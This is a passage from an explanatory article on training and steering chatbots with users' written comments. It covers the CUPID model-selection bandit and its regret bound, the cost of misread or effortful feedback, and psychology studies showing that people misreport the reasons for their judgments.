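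The method relies on scores more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick the positive comments for the second stage. For the first stage, they used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each. This requires knowing which answers are correct, which is easy in mathematics but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

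### Using words to steer a bandit

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) combines comparisons with comments to help people choose a language model. In each round, two models answer the same prompt. The user picks the better answer and can add a comment such as "I need a cheaper model". Another language model reads the comment and marks every candidate model that fits it.

CUPID then scores each candidate model as its estimated value for the user, plus bonuses for uncertainty and for fitting the remark, minus penalties for cost and recent use. The two highest-scoring models compete in the next round. The remark therefore affects which models the user sees, while the user's choices determine the estimated values.

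The paper bounds the harm that a misleading remark can do. Leaving aside uncertainty about what the user wants, the regret in a round is at most

max(0, w − κ),

where w is the width of the uncertainty about the chosen model's value, and κ is the best model's bonus for fitting the remark minus the largest such bonus of any other model. Suppose w is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.2. If the remark fits only the best model, the bound falls to 0.3. If it fits only other models, the bound rises to 0.7.

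If the remark fits the best model and at least one other, κ is 0 and the bound doesn't change. Many natural remarks, such as those about price, meet this condition because several models are usually cheaper than the last one. The bound also allows remarks that mislead in every round to add regret in proportion to the number of rounds, because the bonus never falls below a fixed minimum.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with simulated users, running each of four sets of requirements five times. CUPID found a suitable model every time, with or without remarks.

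| Requirements | Rounds with remarks | Rounds without | Cost with remarks | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2.2 | 4.2 | $0.056 | $0.060 |
| Second set | 1.0 | 1.6 | $0.035 | $0.040 |
| Third set | 2.0 | 2.0 | $0.070 | $0.022 |
| Fourth set | 2.4 | 3.4 | $0.063 | $0.058 |

Remarks saved up to two rounds, but for the third set they saved none and the cost tripled. The remarks were also unusually good, because the program that wrote them had the list of requirements and was told to name one that the last model didn't meet.

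In another test, CUPID still chose better models than two comparison methods when the remarks were gibberish, repeated or deliberately misleading. That test had no version without remarks, so it doesn't show how much harm the bad remarks did. In a study with 51 people, participants rated CUPID's choice as better value than that of a method that ignored cost, with no clear difference in quality. Everyone could write remarks to both systems, so this study also had no version without remarks.

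### Interpretation and effort

A learner can misread a comment. "Too long" might mean that the user wanted one line, or that the important number was in the last paragraph. In Xu and colleagues' theory, occasional misreadings do little harm if they average out. A consistent misreading of size Δ can add a loss of order √Δ in every round, however long the learner continues. With Δ = 0.01, the added loss is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

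Comments also take more effort than button presses, but they can save time overall. If pressing a button takes one second and writing a reason takes 20, ten reasons for the lock take 200 seconds, while finding the code by button presses takes about 5,000 seconds on average. If there were only two possible codes, a single "wrong" would identify the right one, and a reason would add nothing. Reasons help most when there are many possible actions and one fault rules out a lot of them, which is often true of chatbot answers.

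Casual feedback may be good enough for training. In a smaller version of their experiment, Luo and colleagues compared careful reviews with casual remarks in the style of ordinary users. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 27.0% before training to 35.3% with the reviews and 32.8% with the remarks, so the gain from the remarks was about 70% as large. But GPT-5-nano wrote both, and real users may be worse at spotting mathematical errors.

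### When people misreport their reasons

People can also be wrong about the reasons for their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

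In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice they hadn't made by pointing to details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

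Asking people for reasons can change their judgement. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analysed their reasons before rating strawberry jams agreed much less with experts' rankings than students who simply rated the jams. An operator who wants both a rating and a reason should therefore collect the rating first.

A false reason can do more damage than a false rating because it rules out more. If the lock's owner mistakenly says that the third digit is wrong, a trusting learner discards the correct code along with 999 others. Random mistakes take fairly few extra guesses to correct. If the owner is wrong about each digit 10% of the time, independently, the learner can try each of 0000, 1111 and so on up to 9999 seven times and go by the majority of the answers for each digit. After these 70 guesses, there is about a 90% chance that every majority is right.

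Repetition doesn't help if the mistakes are consistent. A user who overrates long answers may sincerely call them "thorough". The stated reason then supports the biased rating instead of correcting it.

These experiments don't show that stated reasons are usually false. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people report causes accurately when the causes are noticeable and plausible. A wrong storage time for rice is a noticeable and plausible cause of a thumbs-down, so a user who gives it as the reason is probably right. An operator can also check the storage time, even if it wasn't what caused the thumbs-down.

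The operator can test other reasons by acting on them. If a user complains that answers are too long, the chatbot can give shorter answers to a random selection of that user's later questions, and the operator can compare the ratings. CUPID similarly uses a user's remark to decide which models to show next, then relies on the user's choices to evaluate them.
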